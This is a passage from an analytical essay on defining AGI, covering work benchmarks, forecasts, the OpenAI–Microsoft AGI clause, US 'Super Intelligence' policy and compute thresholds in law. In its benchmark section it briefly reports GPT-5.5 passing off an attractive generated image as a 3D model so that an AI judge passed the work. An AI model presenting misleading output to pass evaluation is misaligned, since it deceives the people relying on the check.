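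He is right about random guessing. But his reply confirms that the bits measure how rare a result is, and we can infer little from them about what it took to find it. He did not claim otherwise, and defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", the ability to hit small targets in many fields without using too many resources. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who use a similar concept, note that intelligence in this sense doesn't require consciousness. A chess program can steer a game towards a win whether or not it is conscious.

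### A revolution as the yardstick

Other people define advanced AI by the size of its effects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined *transformative AI* as, roughly, AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant to leave the design open, so transformative AI could be one system or many, and it could lack abilities that every child has.

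People who want a numerical measure often use economic growth. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30 per cent, it would double in under three years, and everyone would notice the change, whatever they thought about machine minds.

A system could be transformative AI or AGI without being both. One that did nothing except invent cheap sources of energy might transform the world without being able to hold a conversation. A machine with the full breadth of human ability might transform nothing if each copy cost a billion dollars a year to run. This distinction is useful to a grant-maker deciding what to prepare for, but it means that the definition of transformative AI can't be used to tell whether a machine has general intelligence.

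### What clients would pay for

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in which machines must be able to do the jobs people are paid to do. Two recent benchmarks put part of this idea into practice. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks that experienced professionals modeled on their own work. In both, human judges compare the machine's work with a professional's.

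| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 freelance projects | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations |
| Typical output | Designs, animations, 3D models | Reports, spreadsheets, emails |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 2.5% | About 47% |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 6.3% | 84.9% |
| Latest published score | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |

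A score on either benchmark is the share of tasks on which judges rated the machine's work at least as good as the professional's. The RLI scores for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026) reported a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1 per cent, in *Import AI 464* in early July. The GDPval score for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), and the launch figure comes from Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*.

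GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on about five in six tasks in one benchmark and one in sixteen in the other, although both are meant to measure economically valuable work. A newspaper could therefore cite a respectable source to report either that AI can now do people's jobs or that it still can't.

Most of the gap probably comes from the kind of work in each benchmark. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) says that RLI's makers chose projects whose results a judge could inspect by eye or ear, so it leans towards multimedia, where models are weak. A typical project involves modelling a pair of earbuds in 3D from photographs and making five animations of them. GDPval leans towards research and writing, where models are strong. RLI's projects are also longer, though a few very long ones pull up the average. Scale AI gives a median length of about 11.5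 hours and a median value of $200.

It is less clear whether the two benchmarks' instructions differ. Windfall Trust thinks RLI is harder partly because freelance briefs leave more unsaid. Brand and Burnham found that both benchmarks give the machine everything it needs and nothing irrelevant. They think even very high scores would not mean that AI had automated whole jobs, because workers also have to ask what the client really wants, respond to comments and keep track of several projects at once. People in these professions would instead spend less time producing work and more time planning and checking it.

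The checking is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for RLI and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about the success rate of older models. It then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human judges passed. In one project, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture that came from an image generator. The 3D model itself was a crude, untextured shape, but a judge could discover this only by opening it in the right software.

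This gives some support to Deutsch's claim that a judge needs the ability it is judging. The Center attributes the failure to the judge having the same weaknesses as the workers. Still, the AI judge ranked the models in very nearly the right order, though it estimated the quality of their work poorly. A ranking is often all that a developer needs to improve a model.

Some recent results on this kind of work only compare models with one another. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported results on a new version of GDPval as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. By the usual Elo formula, that gap means judges would prefer Sol's work about 56 per cent of the time. Neither set of ratings shows how often a client would prefer a person's work.

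### Tests that no person would pass

Under a stricter work-based proposal, a machine is an AGI if it could replace people in more than half of all jobs. The obvious objection is that no human has ever been able to do that, so the test would deny general intelligence to everyone we know has it, and it looks more like a test for superintelligence.

MIRI raised the same difficulty about Nilsson's test and gave a partial answer. Many unusually able people might pass most vocational exams if they had a lifetime to train for each one, and a machine that never sleeps or forgets could do that training quickly. The standard would then be what a person could learn rather than what any person has learned. Some people think half of all jobs is not a high bar, since many jobs take only a few weeks to learn.

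The share of human work a machine can do depends on whether one counts jobs or occupations. Suppose a town has ten workers: six cashiers, a surgeon, a plumber, a judge and a pianist. A machine that can only do a cashier's work could do 60 per cent of the jobs but only one of the five occupations.

Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasting questions about AI, proposed a test that people can pass, a much harder version of Turing's game. The conversation lasts at least two hours. The judges and the human players all have expert knowledge of how AI systems fail, and they all try to expose the machine. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human players. With five human players, half the judges would each have to rate it as more human than at least one of them.

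The people taking part in Barnett's test set the standard, so nobody can object that it is superhuman. But the test is again a conversation, and the only result the machine has to produce in the world is a mistaken belief in the judges, as GPT-4.5 did with its shy persona.

### Finding out too late

A definition based on results can be applied only after the results have arrived. People living through the industrial revolution could see new mills and canals, but the name became common in English only in the 1880s, about a century after the change began. If AI is transforming the economy now, the figures that would prove it may be years away. That delay is a serious problem for anyone who has to decide whether to release a system.

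Yudkowsky's examples suggest the reply that one can judge a system by the results one has good reason to expect. People can bet on Kasparov before the game is over, and they can set off for the airport expecting to arrive.

The reply works for Kasparov because he had already won hundreds of games of the same kind. The first machine able to run a large company would have no such record. People would have to predict how well it would do from smaller results, which can be a poor guide. On RLI, models do no worse on projects that take people longer. They fail at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some jobs that would take a person hours. So there is no simple rule for predicting success at one-year projects from success at one-day projects.

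Smaller results still give some warning. The best score on RLI rose more than sixfold in under a year, which nobody could have learned from employment statistics. But anyone who uses that score to predict larger effects is using it as a proxy and has to consider its construct validity, as with any other test.

### The machine and its circumstances

A machine's effects also depend on who uses it and what they let it do. In 1900, two decades after the first power stations, electric motors provided only about a twentieth of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods before the motors paid off. The motor itself worked well, but anyone who judged it in 1900 by its effect on output would have thought little of it.

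The same problem affects Yudkowsky's measure. One commenter pointed out that an extremely intelligent AI on a computer with no connection to the outside world would bring about nothing, and so would score zero. Another imagined telling the village idiot the password to a huge abandoned bank account. The idiot could then achieve things that Einstein couldn't, but nobody would call him more intelligent than Einstein.

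Job statistics are open to the same doubt. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which American companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. Those companies might have cut some of the jobs anyway and blamed AI because it sounded better than falling sales. Others may have used AI instead of hiring and announced nothing, so the count reflects what employers chose to report as well as what AI can do.

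Nilsson avoided this problem by requiring only that machines be *able* to do the jobs. He noted that many present jobs will probably disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did, and a machine should not fail because there is no demand for its work. This standard judges a machine's ability separately from whether anyone uses it. But nobody can observe what a machine would have done if hospitals had bought it and regulators had approved it. Finding out what it could do requires a test, in which someone gives it tasks under controlled conditions.

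This seems to be the most serious objection to defining AGI by results. General intelligence is supposed to be a property of the machine, and a law banning the machine would not make it less intelligent. The objection doesn't apply to transformative AI, since slow adoption does delay a transformation.

### Choosing which results count

Someone also has to decide which results matter. To choose the occupations for GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy, then looked for jobs done mainly on computers. That is a sensible way to study office work, but it leaves out unpaid work such as raising a child at home, which takes about as wide a range of abilities as anything people do.

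OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by whether a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject this definition as impossible to assess, because the list of valuable tasks to test keeps growing. They prefer to ask how fast a system can learn to exceed people at "anything important that we can do". But somebody must still say which tasks are important, and that list will grow too.

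Judging by results therefore still requires a definition, in the form of a list of results. Defenders of the view can accept this and point out that the list is only a specification, which people can write without explaining intelligence.

That is a fair defence against the objection that a definition must wait for a theory. But even with the list, two people who agree on every fact about the work a machine does can disagree about whether it is an AGI, because one cares about office work and the other about kitchen work.

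### Arriving at the airport

The items on such a list will usually be vague as well, but vagueness does less harm when the goal is far off than when it is close. When Yudkowsky's friend sets off from the other side of the city, "the airport" is a clear destination because it rules out most turnings. The airport's exact boundary matters only in the last few hundred metres, when the friend might count as having arrived at the first car park, the terminal door or the gate.

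AGI was a similar target for most of its history. In 1956, or in 2012, researchers could use "a machine with the breadth of ability that people have" as a direction to work in, and no existing program met any sensible version of that definition. By September 2026, when Brockman and Huang said that AGI had arrived or was about to, people could look at the same machine and the same test results and disagree about whether it was AGI.

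A driver can decide whether the car has reached the airport by remembering why the passenger wanted to go there. A passenger catching a plane has to reach the gate before it closes, while one meeting a friend can stop in the arrivals hall. Deutsch's concession that people will know an AGI when they see one may be true of a machine well past every reasonable boundary. It doesn't help with a machine that is past some boundaries and short of others, because which boundary to use then depends on what somebody wants to do with the answer.

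The comparison fails in one respect, because everyone in the car agrees on the direction and can see the distance shrinking, while people also disagree about the route to AGI. If Deutsch is right that better language models bring us no closer to AGI, then some of the work aimed at it has been progress toward something else.

### Two questions, two dates

The choice of result can make a large difference to forecasts. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them about *high-level machine intelligence*, defined as the point when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about *full automation of labour*, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, regardless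 of whether anyone would adopt it.

The combined forecasts gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2047, and of doing every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

The most likely explanation is that the two phrases bring different things to mind. "Every task" may suggest a list of puzzles and chores, while "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons and judges. The people asked about occupations had also just considered specific jobs, which may have made the difficulties more vivid. In a similar survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164, so both forecasts moved a long way in one year but remained far apart. These answers are now almost three years old, and the researchers might well give earlier dates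 today.

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, avoids phrases like "every task" and lists particular feats. For its question on "weakly general" AI, one system has to do all of these:

- pass a typed Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver award
- score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd challenge
- do better than three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
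- explore every room of the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game, after less than 100 hours of play

The question on the first "general" AI system requires passing a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, scoring high on a broad academic exam and on hard programming problems, and having a robot assemble a detailed model car from the instructions.

On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's median forecast was August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second.

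It is clear what these dates predict, which is not true of most AGI forecasts. But machines reached the Winograd pass mark years ago and now have little trouble with school mathematics, so the 2028 date depends heavily on the Atari game, the Turing test, and whether anyone puts one system through all four tests. Someone would also have to stage an equivalent of the Loebner contest, which last ran in 2019. The 2032 date depends partly on robotics, and slow progress on robot hands could delay it by years without affecting the 2028 date.

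## Who decides that a system is AGI: contracts, laws and agreements

Forecasters can ignore a Metaculus question if they think it chose the wrong feats, but a company is bound by the definition in a contract it has signed. The company may lose money on the day a machine meets that definition, so it needs to know who decides whether that has happened, as well as what the words mean.

For years, large sums depended on the definition of AGI in OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

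### Eleven words

"Highly autonomous" presumably excludes a program that needs a person to approve every step, but the charter doesn't specify how much human help it allows. For example, a system might draft a lease alone and then have a lawyer check it, as junior lawyers often do.

The charter uses the plural "systems", so it can be read to include a thousand programs that each beat people at one occupation. Together they might outperform people at most work, although none of them has any breadth. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft uses almost the same words but requires "a highly autonomous system", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Under that wording, a single system has to meet the definition by itself.

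The phrase "outperform humans" does not specify which humans, or at which tasks. A translation program might work a thousand times faster than a professional but make a few more mistakes. A restaurant would prefer it for translating a menu, but a foreign ministry would not want it for a treaty.

The hardest part of the definition is "most economically valuable work". Suppose a country has 100 workers. Sixty are carers, cooks and drivers who earn $20,000 a year each, and forty are office workers who earn $60,000. A system that outperforms only the office workers can do 40 per cent of the jobs, but those jobs account for two thirds of the wages. It therefore meets the definition only if "most" is measured by wages rather than by the number of jobs.

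The system might not meet the definition for long. If firms adopt it, competition could push pay for office work down to $15,000. Office work would then account for only a third of all wages, and the same system would no longer outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Anyone applying the definition can avoid this by specifying a year. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) mentions that forecasters often use the automation of more than 90 per cent of the economic roles of 2025 as a threshold.

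People also change the definition when they repeat it. Fortune (2025) paraphrased it as an AI system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. This version drops the autonomy requirement, includes systems that only match humans, and leaves out physical work. OpenAI has used other wording too. A 2024 copy of its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work.

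A well-funded statistics office could apply the charter's definition. It would list the occupations of some fixed year, weight them by wages or hours, recruit professionals in each, and have judges compare their work with the machine's without knowing which was which. GDPval is a small version of this for office jobs. But the office would have to make these choices itself, and another office could choose differently and reach the opposite conclusion.

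The lack of a precise definition of AGI does little harm in a mission statement. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had breached a charitable trust, partly by violating its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. The Information reports that the judge told jurors "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. The jury could consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises without deciding what would count as AGI.

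### What Microsoft stood to lose

The agreements with Microsoft differed because they might have required someone to decide whether a system was AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that if OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

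According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2025, so it had good reason to want a firmer definition than the one in OpenAI's charter.

In December 2024, a news report quoted by Willison described a firmer definition that the companies had agreed on the year before. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Neither company had published the agreement, and the report relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

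In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the declaration. Several things depended on the verdict:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights, and the exclusive place of its Azure cloud service in selling access to OpenAI's models, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
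- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. Microsoft therefore had less to lose from a declaration of AGI than before, but it still stood to gain if the declaration came late, while OpenAI stood to gain if it came early.

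The announcement did not give the definition the experts would use or identify who would choose them. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the contractual definition and the process had not changed, but the passage Willison quotes does not include the definition. The panel would have had to decide what "most" and "highly autonomous" meant if it used the 2019 wording, and would have needed economists more than AI researchers if it used the reported profit test.

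The arrangement lasted six months, and as far as the companies have announced, no panel had to rule on a declaration under those terms. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, subject to a total cap but "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison takes this to mean that the clause no longer applies, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also takes the phrase about progress to refer to the clause.

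| Agreement | Meaning of AGI | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's definition, applied to one system | OpenAI |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel |
| April 2026 | AGI not mentioned | Nobody |

The companies replaced a judgement about whether a machine is AGI with dates and a sum of money, which both companies can check. When Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived, the payments did not depend on whether he was right. A year earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI that AGI had arrived could have been the first step towards ending them.

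### A hundred billion dollars

A profit figure is a good operational definition of AGI because one accountant can calculate it and another can check it without a theory of intelligence.

The reported wording requires only the *ability* to generate the profits. Judging that ability means forecasting customers, prices and rivals, and two honest experts could disagree about the forecast. This makes the wording slightly less convenient than a definition based on profits actually earned, which would not need a forecast.

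We would learn little about intelligence from either version. The oil company Saudi Aramco made more than $100 billion in 2023, mostly by selling oil and gas. A program that only designed one very successful drug might eventually make that much. A machine with the full breadth of human ability might earn nothing if several companies had equally good ones and competed until the price fell to the cost of the electricity.

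The target could also rise over time. According to California Insider, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board put the company's target return at $92 billion. From 2025 the target was to rise by 20 per cent a year, on top of inflation, until Microsoft had received it. After four such increases it would exceed $190 billion. If the definition of AGI depended on what investors were owed, the same system could count as AGI in one year but not a few years later.

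The figure is still a reasonable thing to put in a contract. The investors wanted to receive their return before the partnership could end, and a threshold set at that return achieves this. Tolman's measure of hunger was useful in the same way. The figure becomes misleading only when someone calls it a definition of general intelligence.

### Super intelligence by executive order

The United States government has provided an even clearer example of a definition that settles a legal question without giving any information about a machine. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term for now means the same as "artificial intelligence" does in an existing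 statute.

The U.S. statute *15 U.S.C. § 9401* defines artificial intelligence as "a machine-based system" that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It adds that such a system perceives its surroundings, builds models from what it perceives and uses them to work out options. A program that learns which films a customer likes and recommends more of them probably qualifies as artificial intelligence under this definition.

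Most people use the word differently. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) uses it for models that exceed human-level intelligence. A White House statement quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also justifies the new name by what "today's frontier systems" can do. But the legal definition doesn't require any particular level of ability, so it covers the film recommender as well as frontier systems.

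The order also gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days, until late November, to send him a proposed legal definition of super intelligence. The proposal must address whether the new definition should change or replace the statutory one. Arnold & Porter notes that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the statute. Other laws rely on the existing definition, so if Congress changes it, many products could fall outside those laws if the new definition is narrow, or more could come under them if it is broad.

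For now, the order imposes no duties on private companies. Around the time the proposal was due, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking and might face a free-speech challenge. Such a requirement would change what companies call their products without telling readers of their filings anything new about what the products can do.

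On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI. Despite the name, none of its four main commitments depends on whether a system is superintelligent. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge.

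The accord applies these measures to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". "Frontier" is also vague, but the signatories have accepted that the term covers them, so this matters little until someone tries to apply the accord to a company that did not sign.

The companies and their auditors will decide whether the companies are keeping their promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. In December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the companies had promised to create the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and that they wanted the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027. People can check whether the companies met those dates without agreeing on what superintelligence is.

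The accord is legally voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. But Arnold & Porter warns that a company that breaks a public promise can face claims for deceptive practices, and that regulators and insurers may come to treat the commitments as the normal standard of care. A court might then have to decide what a "frontier model" is without a definition from the signatories.

### A word people use to give a verdict

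More exact wording would have helped Microsoft, but some philosophers would doubt that it could end the wider argument about AGI. In 1956 W. B. Gallie described *essentially contested concepts*, such as art and democracy. People who use these words competently keep disagreeing about when they apply, even when they share the evidence, because people use them to express approval as well as to describe.

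Gallie imagined a championship for the team that plays best, with no points system to show which team that is. Some supporters admire speed and others strategy, so when they agree about everything that happened in a match, each side will still claim that its own team are the true champions.

Aguilera Briones argues that "intelligence" is at least partly like this. When researchers claimed in 2023 to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people largely agreed about what the model had done and disagreed about whether it counted. The arguments about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 were much the same.

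One of Gallie's conditions is that rival parties recognise a shared example of the concept. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets this condition. AGI seems to meet it, since everyone grants that people have general intelligence, and the disagreement is about which features of people matter.

More test results may therefore not end the dispute, but some of it is about facts. People can find out, for example, whether Marcus was right to expect Astra to struggle with open-ended tasks. Both sides can establish that a machine has a large gap in its abilities, but their values may lead them to disagree about whether the gap disqualifies it as AGI.

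Companies can also profit from keeping the definition vague. Aguilera Briones describes AGI as a "marketing and fundraising banner" that spread faster than anyone gave it testable content, and notes that OpenAI's chief executive has questioned whether the term is useful while the company raises money on the promise of building AGI. If the goal is vague, a company can tell investors that it is close and regulators that it is far away, and nobody can prove either claim wrong.

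The history of the Microsoft clause supports part of this charge. When OpenAI alone could declare AGI, the vague definition gave it leverage over its largest investor. But the vagueness also made the partnership harder to run, and the companies eventually signed terms that didn't use the word. Vagueness seems to suit a company much less in contracts than in public statements. And although OpenAI gained from the vagueness, it may not have chosen the words for that reason.

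People who disagree about a concept can still agree to be bound by a definition. If a lease requires heating in winter and defines winter as November to March, a landlord who thinks winter begins in December still has to turn on the heating in November. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that left out Pluto. Some planetary scientists still object, but textbooks and catalogues generally follow it.

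This is a good reply to anyone who thinks lawmakers have to wait for philosophers, but it has limits. Two companies can stipulate any definition for themselves, but a government imposes its definition on people who did not agree to it, so those people need some way to challenge it. People will also still understand the term in its old sense. Someone who reads that an agency has bought "super intelligence" will not think of a program that recommends films, even if the stipulated definition covers one.

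### Scoring the definitions

If choosing a definition of AGI is partly a choice of values, governments need a way to compare proposed definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) offers a procedure for assessing how well other people's definitions would work as public standards, and does not propose one of its own.

The first step in defining AGI is to decide what the definition is for. Aguilera Briones chooses adjudication, meaning that competent people who don't trust each other should be able to apply the definition and reach the same verdict. Other purposes call for different qualities. For example, a rule meant to stop dangerous systems early should accept some false alarms, which would be unacceptable in a rule that decides whether someone owes a billion-dollar payment.

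The second step is to rate the definition low, partial or high on five criteria, with written reasons. The table gives the ratings for two definitions, the charter's and the popular idea that a machine is an AGI if it does better than people at cognitive tasks.

| Criterion | Better than people at cognitive tasks | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a test that a system could fail? | Partial | Partial |
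| Does it require breadth, over a range fixed in advance? | Low | Partial |
| Does it state whether the system must act on its own? | Low | Partial |
| Is it clear whom or what to compare the system with? | Low | Partial |
| Would the same rule mean the same thing in later years? | Unstable | Partial |

The second criterion is meant to stop people from choosing the tasks after seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who wants a chatbot to count as an AGI could pick the forty tasks it does best. A definition can do well on the third criterion without requiring autonomy. If it states clearly that a system may rely on prompts, a judge can apply that rule.

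The third step is an audit that records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change it. Aguilera Briones keeps the audit separate from the ratings so that readers can see when an interested party controls a definition, even a precise one.

The audit shows that the independent panel in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft dealt with only half of OpenAI's conflict of interest. Under the published terms, the experts could verify a declaration of AGI only after OpenAI made one, so they could reject a premature claim but could not announce AGI if OpenAI kept quiet. Both companies had money at stake, and together they could change the terms. The October announcement mentions no appeal.

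As a last step, Aguilera Briones checks which definitions would support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the popular definition supports it. *Levels of AGI*, the ten-ability score by Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's definition by efficient learning do not. Economic definitions such as the charter's leave the claim undecided, because there is not enough evidence that machines can take over people's work. A sixth position is that AGI is the wrong thing to ask about, so it gives no verdict.

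An official who hears that AGI has arrived can use this to ask which definition the speaker has in mind and why they chose it. But some of the results are already out of date, because they rest on sources from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry scored 24 per cent on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Models have done far better since, so someone would need to run the comparison again.

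Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, rated them and ran the demonstration, and acknowledges that others still need to check whether they would give the same ratings. Three rating levels may also be too few. The charter gets "partial" on everything, so a judge couldn't tell from the ratings that "most economically valuable work" causes far more trouble than "systems".

The procedure also leaves out contractual triggers, the definitions on which money has most obviously depended. Aguilera Briones audits them but does not rate them on the five criteria. A test based on profits actually earned would do very well for having a clear test and a precise standard but badly on breadth, and it doesn't address autonomy at all. Because the procedure gives no total score by design, Microsoft could use it to see what it would give up by choosing the profit test or the charter, but not to determine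 which to prefer.

Somebody therefore still has to choose, and Aguilera Briones wants public institutions to be able to do so, an ability he calls *definitional sovereignty*. Suppose a country taxes companies that operate an AGI and copies OpenAI's definition into its law. If its officials can't test systems for themselves or amend the definition, they will depend on OpenAI to tell them whether OpenAI owes the tax. The country can avoid this even with a borrowed definition, provided that it can audit, dispute and drop it. Moving the decision to a national ministry would not be enough, because a ministry can favour some of its own companies over others.

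The paper claims that people need to fix the meaning of AGI before they apply a rule that depends on the word, but that research on making AI systems safe can go on without a definition. This is narrower than its title, which suggests that definitions have to come first. One rule in the October 2025 agreement avoided the difficulty. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI, but until somebody declared AGI, the models it built that way were subject to limits on computing power, which engineers can measure even while they disagree about what they are building.

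## Thresholds that avoid defining general intelligence

Microsoft and OpenAI solved their problem with the word "AGI" by replacing it with dates and a sum of money. They could do this because they only needed to know when the payments would stop, not whether a machine was generally intelligent.

Yudkowsky calls a question like theirs a *disguised query*. In *Disguised Queries*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he imagines a factory worker who sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins, one for blue, furry, egg-shaped "bleggs" and one for smooth red cubes called "rubes". One day a purple egg arrives, and the worker wonders whether it is really a blegg. The factory uses the metals inside the objects, and nearly all bleggs contain vanadium while rubes contain palladium, so the worker needs to know which metal is in the purple egg.

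Whether to treat an object as a blegg depends on what it is needed for, so "blegg" doesn't simply mean an object that contains vanadium. About 2 per cent of ordinary-looking bleggs contain palladium. Almost all bleggs glow in the dark and hardly any rubes do, and the bleggs with palladium are about as likely to glow as the rest. The factory should put one of these objects in the rube bin, but someone who wants a night light should treat it as a blegg. Once people know which metal an object contains and whether it glows, asking what it really is would tell them nothing more.

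People who ask whether a machine is AGI may want to know different things. An office worker may want to know whether it will take her job, a security official whether it can attack a power grid, and an AI researcher whether it will soon design its own successor. Each can ask their question without using the term "AGI", and the answers can differ for the same machine. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could break into well-protected computer systems, but Astra scored slightly below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on office tasks.

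*Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* recommends routinely avoiding the word, as in the party game where a player must get a partner to guess "baseball" without saying "bat" or "pitch". It recounts a panel at which Jaron Lanier argued that no machine could be intelligent. Yudkowsky asked whether that included a program that rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology and flew off to Alpha Centauri. Even if Lanier refused to call such a program intelligent, anyone responsible for stopping it would face the same problem.

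A word like "blegg" saves work when the features it covers usually occur together. Someone who sees a blue, furry egg can be 98 per cent sure it contains vanadium without cutting it open. "General intelligence" would be just as useful if a machine that was good at law and physics could nearly always run a shop too. Machines' abilities seem to occur together much less reliably than people's, which is a reason to check for each danger separately.

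### Rain in the hills

A definition based on results can settle a bet, but a safety rule has to apply before the harm occurs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, concerns any foreseeable risk that an advanced model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Casualties can be counted only after an incident, but the law is meant to make companies act before one, so it needs an earlier sign of danger.

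Early signs tend to be unreliable. Suppose a town on a river takes six hours to evacuate. Heavy rain in the hills gives a day's warning, but only one such storm in five floods the town. A gauge just upstream is almost always right but gives two hours' warning, and water in the streets is certain evidence of a flood but gives no warning. If the town can use only one sign, it should use the rain and accept four false alarms for every flood, because only the rain leaves enough time to evacuate.

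It can do better by using two. When the rain comes, it brings in buses and tells people to pack, which shortens the evacuation to two hours, and then it waits for the gauge reading before evacuating.

AI developers face the same trade-off. Stronger security around a model can take weeks to set up, and a model can do damage during training and testing, before it is sold. Like the rain, the computing power a developer plans to use gives an early but rough indication of the danger. Tests of what the model can do, like the gauge, track the danger more closely, but they can't be run until there is a model to test.

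### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about three years to reach 10²³ and more than 3,000 years to reach 10²⁶. Together, 100,000 of these chips running at full speed would reach 10²⁶ in less than two weeks.

Developers have to reserve chips before they train a model, so they know roughly how much compute the training will use. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the preamble to the EU's AI Act relies on this. Under the preamble, companies should know before they finish a model that it will pass the Act's compute threshold.

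| Rule | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Over 10²³, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training data |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ | Also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| California and New York, frontier model | Over 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
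| California and New York, frontier model from a developer with annual revenue over $500 million | Over 10²⁶ | Also publish and follow a safety framework |

None of these laws mentions AGI, but they still refer to generality. The EU defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*). This definition is about as vague as Goertzel's example of the average American house. The EU's 2025 guidelines therefore add the figure of 10²³, which Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes as a proxy for generality and capability. An earlier draft proposed 10²².

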